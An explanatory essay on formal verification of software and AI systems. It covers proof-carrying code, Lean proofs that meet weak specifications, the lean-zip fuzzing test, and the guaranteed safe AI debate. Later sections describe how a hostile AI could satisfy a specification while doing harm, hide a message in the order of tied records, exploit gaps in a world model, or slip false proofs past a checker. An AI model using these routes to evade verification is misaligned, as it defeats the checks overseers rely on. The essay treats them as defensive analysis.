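The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. By the next day it had changed the label to "Active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The new label does not mean that the institute has accepted a solution, because the Navier–Stokes problem has it too. MathWorld describes the Riemann Hypothesis as solved, but Navier–Stokes as having only a proposed solution.

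In early December the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules date from before AI. The rules require a solution to have been out in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. If a qualifying journal published Alpöge's proof in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029.

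## Proofs about software and about the physical world

The Riemann Hypothesis has a short formal statement that mathematicians can inspect for years before anyone proves it. A company that wants to prove its software is safe usually has no such statement, so it first has to write down what "safe" means. The proof then has to apply to a program that runs on a real machine and affects other people.

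### Programs that carry their own proofs

Computer scientists were working on proofs from untrusted authors long before AI systems wrote any. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that lets users add programs to its core, where one bad instruction can corrupt the whole machine. (Programmers call this core a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with a proof assistant's kernel.) Their solution was proof-carrying code, in which an author supplies a program together with a proof that it meets the receiver's policy. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the procedure:

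1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform, when it may perform them, and what must be true when the program starts and finishes.
2. The author compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out a formula from the program's machine code. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The receiver checks that the author's proof proves this formula. If it does, the receiver can run the program any number of times without further checks.

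Because of the third step, an author can't get a program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a different one. Altering the program on its way to the receiver usually changes the formula, so the old proof fails. If the altered program still passes, it also obeys the policy. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

Necula's main example is hand-written assembly code that adds up the numbers in a list. The receiver's formula requires the policy to permit reading every memory address that the code reads. The code's author supplies a property that should hold on every pass of the loop, namely that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The formula requires this property to hold when the loop begins, to remain true after each pass, and to imply the policy's condition on the result.

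A program that passes the check reads only permitted memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer. The proof doesn't show that the integer is the correct sum. A program that always returned 0 would pass too, and so would one that ran forever. This guarantee was enough for Necula, who wanted to stop foreign code from corrupting the system around it. A user who relies on the sum would need a stronger policy.

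Proof checking suits AI-written software because it requires no trust in the author. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people can check an AI's proof whether or not the AI shares their aims. Experts used to need years to write such proofs for a large program, and AI provers could greatly reduce that work.

The receiver still has to write the right policy, derive the formula correctly, use a sound checker and run the program it checked. It also needs an accurate description of the processor. But it doesn't have to trust the author's compiler, because the proof is about the machine code the compiler produced.

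### A sorting routine that meets its specification

A specification is the formal statement of what a program should do. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a sorting routine and specifies only that the result must be in order:

```lean
def Ordered : List Nat → Prop
  | [] => True
  | [_] => True
  | a :: b :: rest => a ≤ b ∧ Ordered (b :: rest)

def mySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (l : List Nat) : Ordered (mySort l) := trivial
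```

This routine discards its input and returns an empty list. An empty list is in order because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid even though anyone who uses the routine loses their data.

To fix this, the specification must also require each number to occur as often in the result as in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers occur in both would let the routine turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With the stronger requirement, every list of numbers has exactly one correct result.

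But the specification still doesn't limit how the routine produces the list. A routine that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet the specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years. A routine could also meet the specification while using all the computer's memory or sending a copy of the list to a stranger.

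If the list contains customer records and the routine sorts them by age, the specification doesn't even fully determine the order, because customers of the same age may come in either order. An author could hide a message there. Each pair of customers with the same age can encode one binary digit, and a person who checked the list would still find it correctly sorted.

The receiver can add limits on time and memory, and can list the operations the program may use. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a routine may only read its input and write its output, it can't use the network, even if nobody thought to forbid that. But many useful programs need the network. A program that may query a database could send a query that looks normal but triggers a bug in the database software. To rule that out by proof, the specification would have to describe the database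 software as well.

### Testing a verified library

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the false Collatz disproof to Lean's kernel, tested a library with much stronger proofs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is

```text
decompress (compress data)  =  data      if data is smaller than 1 gigabyte
```

On its own, this would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

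Gopinathan describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original zlib, then had Claude attack the remaining code. He didn't tell Claude that anyone had verified the code, in case Claude gave up early. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files based on past flaws in zlib. After nearly 106 million runs, it had found two bugs.

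One was in Lean's runtime, which reserves n + 24 bytes to store n bytes and did not check whether that sum was too large for a 64-bit number. If it was, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved a tiny block of memory and the program wrote past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code used the size stated in the archive without comparing it with the actual file size, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. Because of the missing comparison, a false size could also trigger the runtime bug.

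No proved property failed, so Gopinathan's title is open to an obvious objection. Nobody had proved anything about the archive code, and every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works. Gopinathan agrees that both bugs lay outside the proofs. But that is little help to someone whose server has crashed and who probably chose lean-zip because they had heard it was verified, without asking which parts.

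Gopinathan was impressed that lean-zip's own code had no memory errors. This is largely due to Lean itself, which prevents most such errors even in unverified code. The unverified archive code, for example, had none either. Fuzzing of this kind also finds crashes much more readily than wrong answers, so the test is only weak evidence that decompression restores the original data. The proof is better evidence of that. Gopinathan also cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which Xuejun Yang and colleagues found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

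### What "cannot compromise soundness" covers

Most software isn't written in Lean, so verifying it in Lean requires translating it first. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how they verified cryptographic code written in Rust for the Ethereum Foundation. They translate the Rust code into Lean with Hax or with Aeneas, the tool used for con-ron. People write the statements to prove, people and AI systems write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. As a result, the paper claims, "AI output cannot compromise soundness."

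That is true of an AI prover's mistakes if the kernel is sound. In the paper's main example, Aleph, one of the two provers, also couldn't make its task easier by changing the statements, because people had already written them, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. But the claim may not hold for a hostile prover, because Lean's kernel still had the bug behind the false Collatz disproof when the paper appeared in May 2026.

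The claim also concerns only the proofs, and several other things can go wrong between a Lean theorem and a running Rust program:

- The translation may change what the program does. A separate analysis had found cases where Hax does this, so the team used it only on simple functions for which they considered it reliable.
- The theorem may be about different code. The tools couldn't translate some of the production code, so the team rewrote the core of one function by hand in a simpler form. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the proof covers the simpler one.
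- The program may depend on code that the tools don't handle, such as external libraries and the parts of Rust programs that programmers mark as unsafe.
- Somebody may have to state axioms about an outside component, and those axioms may be wrong.

The theorems themselves also vary in strength. The team stated six theorems about a function that sets how much a problem shrinks in each round of a cryptographic test. Aleph proved two of them in February 2026, and the other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper came out. Both proved theorems set upper limits on the function's result, so a function that always returned 0, and never shrank anything, would satisfy them. The Lean version of the second theorem is also narrower than the paper's English description, because it covers only the case where no further input is due.

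For the rewritten function, by contrast, the team proved that the result equals the value given by a standard mathematical definition whenever the inputs are within stated limits. Code that returned any other value for those inputs would not satisfy the theorem.

Several companies hope to verify ordinary software with AI and Lean. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reported that the new firm &Truth aims to do in hours or days what takes human experts years. He added that someone must first specify how each application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. Clark Barrett, who co-founded &Truth, also co-wrote a 2024 proposal to provide similar guarantees for AI systems.

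### Certifying AI systems by proof

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had made the bolder proposal that AI systems should discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code. Most of the resulting programs would not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. Computer chips would run only code that came with a suitable proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would also need proofs before acting. People would remain in charge of the specifications, with help from AI.

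Their central argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. That is true, but the argument also depends on the checker being sound, and AI systems have helped people get false statements past Lean's kernel.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more flexible framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. People can be confident in the real system only if two assumptions hold as well:

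```text
proved:     the system meets the specification in every world the model allows
assumed:    the real world is one of those worlds
assumed:    anything that meets the specification is acceptable
```

The paper grades versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For world models, a simulator trained on data that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

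The framework allows for some error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that a system is safe for n steps, the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will soon have a good enough world model. A proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, and he illustrates the difference with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About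 half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She says that a model can be reliable without being exact. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, the model needs to predict only that the temperature will stay below 50, not the exact temperature. Agustín Martinez Suñe adds that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't have to guarantee a failure rate of zero.

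The disagreement is clearest over synthetic DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. Even with a good model, somebody would need to measure the body's starting state, and a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

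Ammann replies that a safety check can solve an easier problem. It could compare each protein that the virus produces with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any of the virus's proteins might help it enter those cells. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but she considers that acceptable. She concedes that the whole system she has in mind is beyond current technology.

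Her check avoids the impossible simulation, but it also narrows the guarantee. It tests only whether a virus can enter a cell, so it doesn't cover the second danger Dickson mentioned, DNA inserted directly into human cells by gene editing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a broad guarantee and a narrow one. The broad one, which Dickson criticises, is a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit for any DNA sequence someone asks a machine to make. The narrow one is a proof that a synthesis machine cannot make certain pathogens. It is much more feasible because it requires only a list of those pathogens and a way to recognise them, but it doesn't protect against unlisted pathogens.

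Ammann also wants to monitor systems while they run. In one design, an advanced AI controls a machine only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. The guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is a way to notice when the model is wrong. So a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* wasn't quite fair in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But monitoring works only if the error shows up in the measurements before the harm becomes irreversible.

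Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them rather than one with different wiring or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular machine. She acknowledges that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

The two sides agree most about software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann thinks securing critical software would be a major achievement even if the approach never extended further. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

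Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and developments in 2026 mostly fit that. AI systems can now write a 17-million-line proof of a famous conjecture, while verifiable world models are at a much earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learning models with measurable error, but presents fully verifiable ones as a goal. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

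### Which part could a hostile author exploit?

The verifier is the best protected of the three parts, because people can run several checkers on a proof and recheck the proof whenever someone fixes one of the checkers.

An author can exploit the specification without a bug by finding a plan that meets every written condition and still does harm, as the empty list did. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about a related problem, Goodhart's law. A measurable substitute for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system starts to optimise against it.

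The world model is probably the weakest part when a system acts outside a computer. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ holds only if ε bounds the model's error rate on the plans the author chooses, which may be much higher than its error rate on typical plans. If a model wrongly classes one plan in a million as safe, an AI that examines ten million plans will find about ten of these, and a hostile AI can submit one of them with a valid proof. More search makes such plans easier to find, just as it gives a prover more chances to find a flaw in a checker.

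A hostile AI could do more damage if it helped write the model. It could leave out one way of causing harm, and every later proof would be valid for a world in which that harm can't happen. Ammann therefore wants only narrow AI systems to help with modelling, and wants people to be able to audit the result. But an auditor would have to notice what is missing from a large model, which is harder than finding a mistake in a line of text.

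Ammann defends against hidden messages by requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so the AI can only give that answer or refuse. For the customer records, the receiver could specify that customers of the same age appear in order of account number, which leaves exactly one correct list. Most engineering problems are harder to handle this way, because a bridge or a drug can have many acceptable designs. The receiver could ask for the cheapest design, but the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper one meets the specification. Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice can carry when uniqueness is too difficult to prove. Neither method helps if the specification permits a harmful design, since the only correct answer may then be the harmful one.
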